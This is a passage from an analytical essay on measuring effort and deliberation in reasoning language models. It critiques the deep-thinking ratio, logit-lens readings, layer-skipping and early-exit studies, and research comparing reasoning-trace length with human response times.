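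Only "13" and "7" are deep-thinking tokens, so the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. Chen and colleagues show a somewhat similar pattern in a real answer, where words such as "and" and "is" often settled early and what followed an equals sign tended to settle late.

The token "so" counts as settled at layer 4 because the formula uses the smallest distance reached so far. Layers 5 to 9 then revise it heavily, which the score is supposed to detect but misses. If a token had to stay within 0.5 to count as settled, "so" would settle at layer 10 and the ratio would be 0.6.

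The threshold is also lenient. When the final layer gives a token a probability of 1, an earlier layer falls within the 0.5 threshold once it gives that token a probability of about 0.29. A layer can therefore count as settled while it still gives a different token a higher probability.

### Five bins and thirty-two correlations

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three reasoning settings each. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. For each of the 32 combinations of model, setting and benchmark, they sampled 25 answers per question, sorted the answers into five bins by their ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins.

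The deep-thinking ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations. One of the two exceptions was large, at −0.657 for Qwen3 on AIME 2024. The same procedure gave an average of −0.594 for token count, so longer answers tended to be less accurate, and 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence.

These correlations sound stronger than they are, because averaging within bins removes most of the variation between answers. Suppose accuracy in five evenly spaced bins is 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74%. The correlation across bins is 1, but the correlation between an individual answer's bin and whether it is correct is only about 0.03. With five points, a correlation must also exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and 12 of the 32 do. Their consistency across combinations is better evidence than the size of any one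 correlation, although the combinations share models and questions, so they are not independent.

The ratio isn't just an inverse measure of token count. At GPT-OSS-120B's low setting, longer answers were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks, and the ratio still correlated positively with accuracy on all three. It might be closer to a measure of confidence. Chen and colleagues compare how well the ratio and the confidence measures predict accuracy, but they don't report how strongly the ratio correlates with those measures, which a test of discriminant validity would need.

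### Choosing answers by their first fifty tokens

They also used the ratio to choose between answers. Their method, Think@n, starts 48 answers to a question, keeps the half with the highest ratios after 50 tokens, and takes a majority vote among those. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model and questions | Vote of all 48 | Half with the highest confidence | Half with the highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
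| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 73.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Selecting by ratio was at least as accurate as the full vote every time and used about half the tokens. The experiment compares answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

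The gains are small, though. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the two extra points for GPT-OSS-120B are less than one question. In a separate test of how many tokens to read, the full vote on what seem to be the same answers is 90.0% accurate instead of 92.7%, which gives some idea of the noise. A random half of the answers would also have taken about half the computation, and its vote would probably have been nearly as accurate as the full one. The comparison doesn't include a random half, so it is hard to know how much of the result is due to the ratio.

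It is unclear what the ratio measures in those 50 tokens. Selecting answers by their first 50 tokens gave 94.7% accuracy on AIME 2025, and selecting by the whole answer gave 94.0%. The answers average 6,400 tokens, so the first 50 are less than 1% of an average answer, and in them the model often does little more than restate the question and propose some coordinates. A ratio taken over so few tokens may help predict which answers are correct, but that doesn't make it a measurement of the effort spent on the whole answer.

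### Accuracy as the judge of effort

The deep-thinking ratio passes the circularity test that germane load failed, because its calculation doesn't use the correct answer. A wrong answer can therefore have a high ratio, and for Qwen3 on AIME 2024, wrong answers tended to have higher ratios than correct ones.

The problem is in how Chen and colleagues defend the score. They tried two other distances in place of the Jensen–Shannon divergence: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another way to compare two sets of probabilities, and the angle between hidden states. The correlations with accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B were:

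| Distance | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Angle between hidden states | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| Kullback–Leibler | −0.698 | 0.409 |

They concluded that these results justify the Jensen–Shannon version. But if all three versions measured effort, they should roughly agree. On AIME 2025, two of them give opposite results on whether correct answers took more effort. We can't use accuracy to decide which is right, because a model can spend a lot of effort and still get the answer wrong.

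The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because it used a threshold of 0.5 for all three measures, which makes the Kullback–Leibler test for settling much stricter. When the final layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer has to give that token a probability of about 0.61 to get within 0.5 on Kullback–Leibler divergence (with natural logarithms), but only about 0.29 on Jensen–Shannon divergence (with base-2 logarithms).

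They chose the thresholds in the same way. They preferred 0.5 to 0.25 partly because the lower value gave a flatter relationship with accuracy, and they chose 0.85 for the depth fraction because the combination gave a reliable trend with high correlations. They made these choices on models and benchmarks that also appear in the main results, so the average of 0.687 is probably slightly too high. Their account of the depth fraction also conflicts with their formula. Lowering the fraction brings more layers into the deep range, which should raise the ratio, but they report that the ratio fell.

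The case against token count has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues reject token count because longer answers are often wrong, but that is a good reason only if effort has to lead to success. A model that writes 20,000 tokens on a bad idea has still used a lot of computation. An effort score chosen for its correlation with accuracy is therefore open to a milder form of the circularity objection to germane load.

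### Higher settings and lower ratios

A manipulation check tests a measure more directly. The experimenter changes something that should change the construct and sees whether the measure moves in the right direction. GPT-OSS is nearly ideal for this because a user can change its reasoning setting without changing its weights.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues varied the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Higher settings improved accuracy but lowered the deep-thinking ratio, so the ratio failed the manipulation check. Within one setting, answers with higher ratios tended to be more accurate, but across settings this relationship reversed, so a developer who chose the setting with the highest ratio would get the least accurate answers.

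They suggest that at higher settings the model may revise each token less but write many more tokens, so that it does more computation in total. Longer answers also increase the total token count, which is the denominator when calculating the share of deep-thinking tokens.

Dividing by the total number of tokens can hide an increase in deep-thinking tokens. Suppose an answer has 4,000 tokens on the low setting, 800 of them deep-thinking, and 16,000 on the high setting, 2,240 of them deep-thinking. The share of deep-thinking tokens falls from 20% to 14%, even though their number nearly triples. The obvious fix is to report the number instead of the share.

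But using the number of deep-thinking tokens instead of the ratio would probably spoil the main result. Chen and colleagues print two answers by GPT-OSS-120B to the same geometry question. The wrong answer has 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9%, or about 3,850, are deep-thinking tokens. The correct one has 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0%, or about 710, are. Measured by the number of deep-thinking tokens, the wrong answer took more than five times as much effort. I think that could be a reasonable description of effort, but it would make the number a poor way to pick out correct answers.

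Every token goes through every layer on every setting, so the other half of the explanation, that computation moves away from depth, can't be literally true. At most, predictions settle in earlier layers. Repetition in long answers could be enough to cause this. Chen and colleagues noticed that the answer "13" showed up in earlier layers once the model had written it, and a model that restates its results many times will produce many such tokens. To test this, researchers could run the model over the same finished text under the low and the high setting. If the ratios matched, the setting would have changed what the model wrote and not how it processed each token.

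Some independent evidence on depth and length comes from *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), which compared models trained to write long reasoning traces with the models they started from. One of its measures is the layer at which the logit lens has come at least halfway to the final prediction. On three sets of questions, this was layer 40, 39 and 41 for the 48-layer reasoning model, and 40, 40 and 42 for the original. So reasoning at length doesn't seem to require more depth, but it didn't replace depth either. The measure is not very stable (for the smallest reasoning model it gave layers 20, 1 and 24), and the study compared different models rather than different settings of one model.

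Chen and colleagues accept that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings. De Jong made the same complaint about effort ratings.

They could still rightly reply that a good predictor of correct answers is useful whatever anyone calls it, and Think@n needs nothing more. But they would then have to give up the explanation that an answer was correct *because* the model thought harder, along with the advice based on it. They suggest that future work might induce "deeper, more computationally intensive reasoning", but the one change in their experiments that reliably made GPT-OSS more accurate lowered the ratio. A score that is only a predictor also has to be judged against other predictors, such as a probe trained on the first 50 tokens of answers that turned out right or wrong. The ratio would keep the advantage of needing no training.

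### Late settling and the logit lens

The share of tokens that settle late varies a lot between models. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used a stricter definition, which counts a token as settled only once the most likely token matches the final one and stays the same. The share that settled in the top quarter of layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. This gap is poor evidence that GPT-OSS makes two and a half times as much effort. The Llama model also tended to repeat itself, using only 45 different tokens in one run of 2,048.

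Part of the late settling may come from the logit lens itself, because a prediction could be in place long before the lens can decode it. The lens decodes a middle layer as if it stored its prediction in the same format as the last layer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the formats may differ. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that the top predictions the lens gives for early layers are hard to trust.

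Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, read hidden states by passing them through the model's remaining layers with limited access to the earlier text. On average, these readings agreed with the model's final choice throughout the last 81% or 82% of the layers in two models, compared with the last 11% at most for ordinary lenses. In a 32-layer model, the readings would settle around layer 6 with the new method and around layer 28 with an ordinary lens. The new method isn't a fairer test of effort, because it uses the remaining layers to make its reading. It shows that the hidden state already leads to the answer, and the lens shows that the answer isn't yet in its final form, but neither shows when the model has finished computing it.

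### Removing layers to see what mattered

Researchers have to change a model's computation to find out which parts of it mattered. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the token the model was about to write, but it had little effect on the computation for later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token and doesn't compute intermediate results that the model can reuse.

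This raises a doubt about the deep-thinking ratio, which counts revision in exactly those layers. If late revision helps solve the problem, it should affect what the model writes afterwards. Researchers could test this by keeping the written tokens fixed and skipping late layers at the deep-thinking tokens, then at an equal number of other tokens. If later predictions changed more in the first case, that would suggest the deep-thinking tokens matter more than the others.

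Csordás and colleagues also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later computation. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. They used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small effect.

With a more controlled task, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found partial evidence that models do use more layers on harder problems. The models read short family stories and had to name one relationship, such as "grandson", in a single token, so the length of the answer couldn't vary. The number of relationships in the chain set the difficulty. In some of the larger models, the logit lens showed the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Replacing individual hidden states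 also showed that models generally used more layers to combine information when the chain was longer. The effects were clearer in models trained on the task, especially when the training damaged their other abilities.

In one of their results, Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer at intermediate layers in up to 50% of cases on the longest chains, but in only 10% at the final layer, where it often produced a blank instead. They suspect that the prompt format was wrong for the model. A token like that could settle very late and count as deep-thinking, even though the late layers had only replaced a correct answer with a blank.

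### What an effort setting changes

The GPT-OSS experiment relied on the setting to change how much the model worked, and experimenters can't take this for granted. In July 2026, Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tried all five effort settings of Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic. They gave it 18 dilemmas, such as whether to favour loyalty or fairness, and asked for a one-letter answer 40 times per dilemma at each setting. They then counted how often the model did any reasoning before it answered:

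| Setting | Answers with reasoning, out of 720 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 0 | 0% |
| High | 24 | 3.3% |
| Extra high | 81 | 11.2% |
| Maximum | 157 | 21.8% |

The choices hardly changed. Won and colleagues point out that the setting made the model more likely to reason, which is different from making it reason more deeply when it did. Averages hide this distinction. If the model wrote 500 reasoning tokens whenever it reasoned, the average per answer would rise from 0 on the low setting to 109 on the maximum, and a graph of the averages would look like a steady increase in effort, even though almost four in five answers at the maximum would contain no reasoning.

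The same setting can also produce reasoning more or less often in different conditions. Given the dilemmas in Korean with reasoning explicitly switched on, Claude Opus 5 reasoned before 68.3% of its answers at maximum effort. Claude Opus 4.8 differed in the other direction, reasoning before 78% of its answers in English and 21% in Korean.

An effort setting only requests more work, so a manipulation check must first confirm that the model did more. An effort score that stayed flat between Claude's low and medium settings on these dilemmas would be correct. It would also help to report separately how often a model reasons and how much it writes when it does. The failure with GPT-OSS remains even with this check, because Chen and colleagues report that the higher settings produced longer reasoning and more total computation.

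### Models that can stop early

Some models use more computation on some tokens than on others. In an early-exit model, a token can skip the remaining layers once the prediction looks good enough. *TIDE* (2026), for example, adds small classifiers that decide when a token can leave. A recurrent-depth model repeats the same block of layers a variable number of times, and *AdaPonderLM* (2026) describes a version that adjusts the number for each token. In these models, an engineer can look up exactly how many layers or steps a token received, without a lens. Researchers could use those counts to calibrate effort scores, much as ice and boiling water provided fixed points for thermometers.

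Comparing a score only with the step at which the model stopped would be a mistake. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a recurrent-depth model in which a token can exit when two successive steps make nearly the same prediction. The deep-thinking ratio also depends on when predictions stop changing, so the two would agree even if neither had anything to do with effort. The classifiers in *TIDE* have the same drawback, because they are trained on how similar each layer's hidden state is to the last one. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that even that similarity isn't enough to make stopping safe.

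A better standard comes from making the model stop. The experimenter runs it for one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and records the smallest number after which its output no longer changes. This is a direct measure of the computation that mattered to that token. The number of steps the model actually ran is the computation used, and the experimenter can set it at will. Suppose a token needs six steps:

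| Steps run | Steps needed | Point at which the token settles | In the last 15% of the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% | Yes |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | No |
| 16 | 6 | 38% | No |
| 32 | 6 | 19% | No |

A score like the deep-thinking ratio, which is based on whether a token settled near the end, goes down as the model does more work, so it tracks neither the steps run nor the steps needed. A score equal to the settling step would be 6 each time and would at least track the steps needed. Researchers could then check whether it ranks different tokens correctly, and whether it still does so for tokens the model gets wrong.

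The outputs of real models don't always settle. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) describes models whose answers get worse when they run for longer. It finds something similar in written reasoning, where one reasoning model's score fell from 0.82 to 0.00 with a larger budget. This is another reason not to use accuracy as the standard, since a valid measure of computation used should rise in these cases even though accuracy falls.

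Human judgments of difficulty would not be a reliable standard either. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* stopped fairly early on high school mathematics and averaged 3.5 more steps on questions about moral scenarios. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that most questions in a broad knowledge test needed only an intermediate number of steps, while a minority needed them all. It would be interesting to know which questions needed every step and whether an effort score could predict them.

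A score that passed these tests might still fail on a standard transformer. A recurrent-depth model uses the same weights at every step, and developers often train it to give sensible predictions after different numbers of steps, so its intermediate states are probably easier to read than a standard transformer's. Curth and colleagues' family stories are a reasonable substitute for testing standard transformers, because they fix the length of the answer and vary how much information the model has to combine. The deep-thinking ratio could be tested on them with fairly little compute.

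## Deliberation: what the length of a reasoning trace shows

Deliberation is work that continues or stops according to a decision about whether more of it is worthwhile. It differs from duration, which is only how long the work lasts. A printer takes longer to print a long document than a short one, but it doesn't decide whether to go on to the next page. Deliberation also differs from difficulty, which depends on the problem and the solver, and from effort, which is the amount of work, regardless of what kept it going.

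Reasoning models have something that could count as a decision to stop, even if they aren't aware of choosing anything. At each point in its reasoning trace, a model assigns a probability to a marker that ends the trace, and the reasoning stops when the software picks that marker. It matters whether the probability rises because the model has found and checked an answer, or because traces for similar questions usually end at about this length. We can't tell which from the number of tokens in the trace, because that only measures how long the reasoning lasted.

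### Two solvers who take the same time

Suppose that Anna and Ben each spend two minutes on every easy problem and ten minutes on every hard one. If we interrupted them during a hard problem and asked for an answer, their chances of being right would be:

| Minutes worked | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 35% | 40% |
| 6 | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | 65% | 40% |
| 10 | 80% | 40% |

Anna makes progress the whole time. Ben has one good idea, then gets stuck and repeats the same steps until he gives up. Their times have a correlation of 1 across problems.

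Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, describes the decision to continue with a formula based on work by Russell and Wefald (1991):

value of continuing = E[V(after one more step) − V(now)] − κ

V is the value of the best answer the solver could give at that moment, E is the solver's expectation, and κ is the expected gain needed to justify the step. If two minutes of work must add ten percentage points of accuracy to be worthwhile, Anna is right to go on each time, because she gains 15. Judged by his actual gains, Ben should stop after four minutes, but the formula uses expected gains, and he may have had good reason to think he was close. A long failed attempt can therefore come from a reasonable decision to continue as well as from repeating the same unproductive steps.

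### Seconds and tokens on seven tasks

In November 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which compares reasoning traces with human thinking. They gave people and models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' traces. They didn't time the models because a model's speed depends more on the hardware than on the problem, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*.

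The seven kinds of problem were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgments about whether statements are consistent, problems about the order of several things, questions about everyday physical and social situations, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both.

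*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with human response times on seven tasks. Within a task, the two correlated at 0.57 on average. Across the seven tasks, average trace length and average response time correlated at 0.97.

The second number is more striking but less informative. It comes from only seven points, and the tasks differ so much that many measures would put them in a similar order. People also answer ARC puzzles by colouring in a grid, so they spend some of their time clicking. The correlation of 0.57 is better evidence because it comes from problems of the same kind. It means trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human time.

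De Varda and colleagues concluded that reasoning models mirror core features of the complexity that people face. They didn't claim that the models think as people do, and de Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. Their result is good evidence that trace length at least roughly follows difficulty, but it isn't evidence about deliberation, because Anna and Ben would get the same correlation with human times.

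### Three letters and three replies

Early in 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, printed three critical letters. De Varda and colleagues replied to each.

Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and compared them to a bird and a car. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match was still worth explaining. They placed it at the "rational" level, which concerns what a problem requires of any sensible solver, not the steps a particular solver takes. *Critical Thinking* (2025) describes one requirement that could produce such a match. In its tasks, a model has to follow a simple machine as it moves from state to state. The trace length that gave the best chance of a correct answer grew with the number of moves, but not with the number of states in the machine. A person and a model will both take longer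 to follow 50 moves than five, however each works internally.

In the second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace altogether. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as many tokens for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, which took people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggested that models may simply have learned from training examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions.

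They argued that if the correlation reflected human-like reasoning, longer traces should have made the model more accurate. This doesn't follow for easy problems. A person who spends an extra minute on 7 + 5 won't do any better, and the reasoning models in Wang's data got every arithmetic problem right. The finding matters more for deliberation, because if a model can answer just as well with a much shorter trace, most of the longer one added nothing to V in the formula. In that case, continuing was not worthwhile on those tasks, however well the trace's length matched the time people took.

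In the third letter, Yueqing Hu suggested that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps set up the next tokens without showing the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace needn't be faithful for its length to predict the effort of human thinking. People's accounts of their own thinking aren't fully reliable either. The reply works for a token count, which doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, but not for reading the trace to find out whether the model is making progress.

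### Three settings and nearly the same traces

Hu and Tianhong Wang (not the Wang of *Humans Disengage*) then tested the comparison on GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, using all seven tasks except ARC. The correlations with human time were positive for every task and setting, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. Across tasks, they were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892 at the three settings.

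Hu and Wang concluded that the match is stable and that models acquire it in training. But they had noted in their methods that stable correlations would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the traces. Traces were about equally long at every setting on arithmetic and changed only modestly on the other tasks, so Hu and Wang largely measured similar traces three times. They suggest that the setting works as an upper limit, which short traces never reach.

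Their arithmetic results are a better answer to Vankov and colleagues. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that required it, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder problems took more tokens, as expected. The three settings gave nearly the same traces, so this is closer to 16 independent comparisons than 48, but even 16 would be hard to explain by chance. A small difference in the expected direction is also compatible with Vankov's finding that the counts were similar.

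Some of these differences may only reflect copying, because a model that restates the problem needs more tokens for three numbers than for two. Carrying is a more useful test because it doesn't make the problem longer. It slowed people down significantly on problems in digits but not on problems in words, and GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more when problems in digits required carrying. Hu and Wang treat this as a detailed match with human difficulty. But the effect of carrying can be significant for digits and not for words without the two effects being reliably different, so the match in pattern is weaker than the match in direction.

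Hu and Wang also cite an earlier experiment in which models trained by reinforcement learning had an average correlation with human times of 0.64. Student models that learned to imitate such models' traces averaged only 0.34. If the correlation came entirely from copying long solutions to hard problems, as Vankov and colleagues suggested, the students' correlation should have been about as high as their teachers'. But the students may have been worse at judging difficulty in general, so the result doesn't rule out that explanation.

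### Registering difficulty and allocating deliberation

In June 2026, Wang separated two questions that measurements of trace length had combined. Difficulty registration is whether a solver's work varies with the difficulty of the problem. Deliberation allocation is how the solver distributes further work after running into difficulty. Anna and Ben register difficulty equally well but allocate their deliberation differently.

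Wang reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues and the studies they had drawn on, covering six reasoning models and three tasks. The main task was H-ARC, which has 400 ARC puzzles and 4,091 human attempts. For the five models with enough data, the rank correlation between trace length and human time ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a separate reasoning trace, had a correlation of −0.05. So the reasoning models' trace length did track human difficulty on these puzzles, but only weakly.

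To study allocation, Wang compared attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. Mixing different problems can give the wrong answer here, as in this invented example:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, averaging 60 seconds | 2, averaging 50 seconds |
| Hard | 2, averaging 300 seconds | 8, averaging 240 seconds |
| Both | 10, averaging 108 seconds | 10, averaging 202 seconds |

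On each problem, the successful attempts took longer than the failed ones. Overall, though, the failed attempts took almost twice as long, because most of them were on the hard problem. Similarly, when people attempted H-ARC, successful attempts on any given puzzle took longer, but failed and successful attempts took about the same time overall.

Wang therefore used a regression that gives each problem its own baseline. The outcome is the logarithm of time or tokens. A positive number in the next table means that successful attempts at the same problem were longer, and a negative number means that failed ones were:

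| Task | People | Models | Models minus people, fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (H-ARC) | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning (INTUIT) | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning (Cortes) | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones (a log difference of 0.24), while the models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones. The combined estimate is −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). Intuitive reasoning showed the same pattern, although the difference for people could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

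Of the three differences between people and models, the one on relational reasoning is the largest but the least convincing. When Wang analysed the two groups separately, successful attempts were longer for both. The difference appeared only in the combined analysis, where the figure for models changed from +0.31 to −0.50. That analysis sets one baseline per problem for everybody, and people made about 97% of its 13,888 attempts. The baseline therefore doesn't allow for problems that are harder for models than for people, on which models may write long traces and fail. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task.

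*How AI agents search* reports that when AI agents looked up information, correct answers usually came with shorter and less repetitive traces, but the effects were generally small and some agents didn't show them.

### One attempt per problem

The main limitation of Wang's study is that each model made only one scored attempt at each problem. A person's successful attempt at a puzzle can be compared with other people's failures, but a model's success can only be compared with the failures of different models. Suppose that DeepSeek-R1 solves a puzzle in 8,000 tokens, and another model writes 20,000 tokens and gets it wrong. The analysis counts this as a failed attempt that ran longer on the same problem. But the puzzle may have been harder for the second model, and its longer trace would then reflect that difficulty.

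Adjusting for how much each model usually writes doesn't solve this, because a puzzle can be unusually hard for one model. The models got only 247 of 1,637 scored attempts at H-ARC right, so there were also fairly few puzzles that one model solved and another failed. Running each model 50 times on each puzzle would help most. If a model's failures were still longer than its successes on the same puzzle, differences between models or puzzles couldn't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 answers per question when they tested the deep-thinking ratio, so repeated runs on this scale are feasible.

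The human data have a similar gap, because they don't identify who made which attempt. If some volunteers hurried and others took care, the careful ones would take longer and solve more puzzles, even if no one adjusted their approach to how a puzzle was going. Wang acknowledges both limitations and describes the results as associations across populations.

If the difference is real, a simple stopping rule could explain why the models' reasoning traces are longer when they fail. Someone looking for lost keys stops when they find them, and otherwise searches until it is time to leave. Their failed searches will be longer than their successful ones, even though they haven't decided badly. A model that stops when it finds a rule that fits the example grids, and otherwise keeps going, would also produce longer traces when it fails. The human pattern needs a further explanation, because people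 must have abandoned some puzzles early.

The H-ARC action records partly support this. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early and others worked hard and still failed. Controlling for the number of edits reduced the extra time on successful attempts from 27% to 13%. Wang takes this as a sign that people who succeeded were more engaged. However, people who work out the rule must still fill in the whole grid, which takes more edits than giving up, so part of the extra time may have come after they finished thinking.

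Wang also compared the text of successful and failed traces, controlling for length. On H-ARC, failed traces had 0.43 more hedges, such as "wait" and "actually", per 1,000 characters. On the relational problems, failed traces repeated 7.4 percentage points more of their five-word sequences. This looks more like Ben than Anna. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong, so the pattern doesn't depend on a separate reasoning trace.

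To test whether the extra work helps, Wang proposes repeatedly giving the same model randomly chosen token budgets on the same problem. That would produce a table like the one for Anna and Ben. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, a good policy might still produce long failures. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra tokens would be contributing little.

### When the answer is already fixed

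A researcher can also stop a trace at several points and make the model answer immediately. Suppose a trace has 2,000 tokens, and the model answers 36 after 500 tokens, then 42 after 1,000 and at every later point. The second half of the trace didn't change the answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) studies how accuracy and the model's commitment to an answer can change over the course of a trace.

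Much of a trace may have little influence on the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. The study found that on mathematics questions, 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and removing half of those steps barely affected performance.

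That is strong evidence against treating every token as useful work, but it doesn't show that the steps were pointless when the model wrote them. A researcher who has the whole trace can see that the answer stayed at 42, but at token 1,000 it might still have changed. Suppose that a check takes 100 tokens and corrects a mistake in one of every 50 traces. In the other 49 it doesn't change the answer, so the model uses an average of 5,000 tokens on checks for each correction. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much a correct answer matters.

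A more direct test of deliberation would record the probability the model assigns to the marker that ends the trace. If this probability rose soon after the answer became stable, and rose less while the model was still switching between answers, the decision to stop would depend on progress. If the probability depended only on the number of tokens so far, the model would be stopping regardless of its progress.

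Stopping traces early can also give misleading results. Suppose a researcher cuts a trace after 4,000 tokens, lets the model write 2,000 more, and finds that it now solves a problem it couldn't solve from an earlier cut. The model may have made a breakthrough between the two cuts, or the later cut may just be close enough to the end that the rest of the solution fits into 2,000 tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) added a control in which the model starts from scratch with the same total budget, here 6,000 tokens. If it succeeds just as often, the first 4,000 tokens gave it no advantage over a fresh start.

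After adding this control and one for problem difficulty, Bulut found little support for breakthrough moments or for the idea that one can tell early whether a trace will succeed. This is a reason for caution about *Tracing the Traces*, which predicts which traces will succeed from how a model's hidden states change as it reasons. Such a prediction can save computation whatever it is based on, but it is evidence about how well the reasoning is going only if it distinguishes good from bad traces for the same problem.

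### "Wait" and other signs of thinking

Words such as "wait" and "hmm" look like signs of deliberation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts them in 6,023 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The answers contained an average of 106 such words, and wrong answers contained twice as many as correct ones. Wrong answers may also have been longer, so the words were not necessarily more frequent in them.

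Ding and colleagues then made the model much less likely to write eight such expressions, including "wait", "maybe" and "but". Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems stayed about the same at every level of difficulty, and its answers were about 1,000 tokens shorter. So the words are mostly unnecessary for this model. The experiment doesn't show that checking is unnecessary, because a model can check a result without writing "wait" first.

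They also inserted one "wait" into each of 100 answers that had none. Over the next 20 tokens, another "wait" was about 100 times more likely. Some of the hedging in long, failed traces may therefore come from earlier hedging rather than new doubt about the answer. If so, counting these words would be a poor way to measure how often a model reconsiders.

Researchers have also looked for signs of thinking in hidden states. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each hidden state into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. The researchers compared the model's normal reasoning with a mode in which it had to answer without a trace. The most active feature during reasoning often responded to phrases such as "Wait, let's see", and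 they called it a "reasoning monitor".

Its strength was 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones, so it doesn't register difficulty. It might still be involved in deliberation, since a solver can monitor progress on easy and hard problems alike. Cheng and colleagues tested its influence by suppressing it and two other highly active features, one at a time:

| Suppressed feature | Length of output | Words such as "wait", per 1,000 tokens | Answers still in the required format |
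|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +454% | +34.2 | 0% |
| 4416 (the "reasoning monitor") | +410% | −19.4 | 10% |
| 8893 | +107% | −4.3 | 0% |

Suppressing any of the three features made the output longer, but suppressing only one of them made the "thinking" words more frequent. The output with feature 4416 suppressed was longer than the normal output and shorter than the output with feature 28634 suppressed, but it had a lower rate of these words than either. This is a reversed association, so length and the rate of "thinking" words can't both rise steadily with a single quantity called deliberation.

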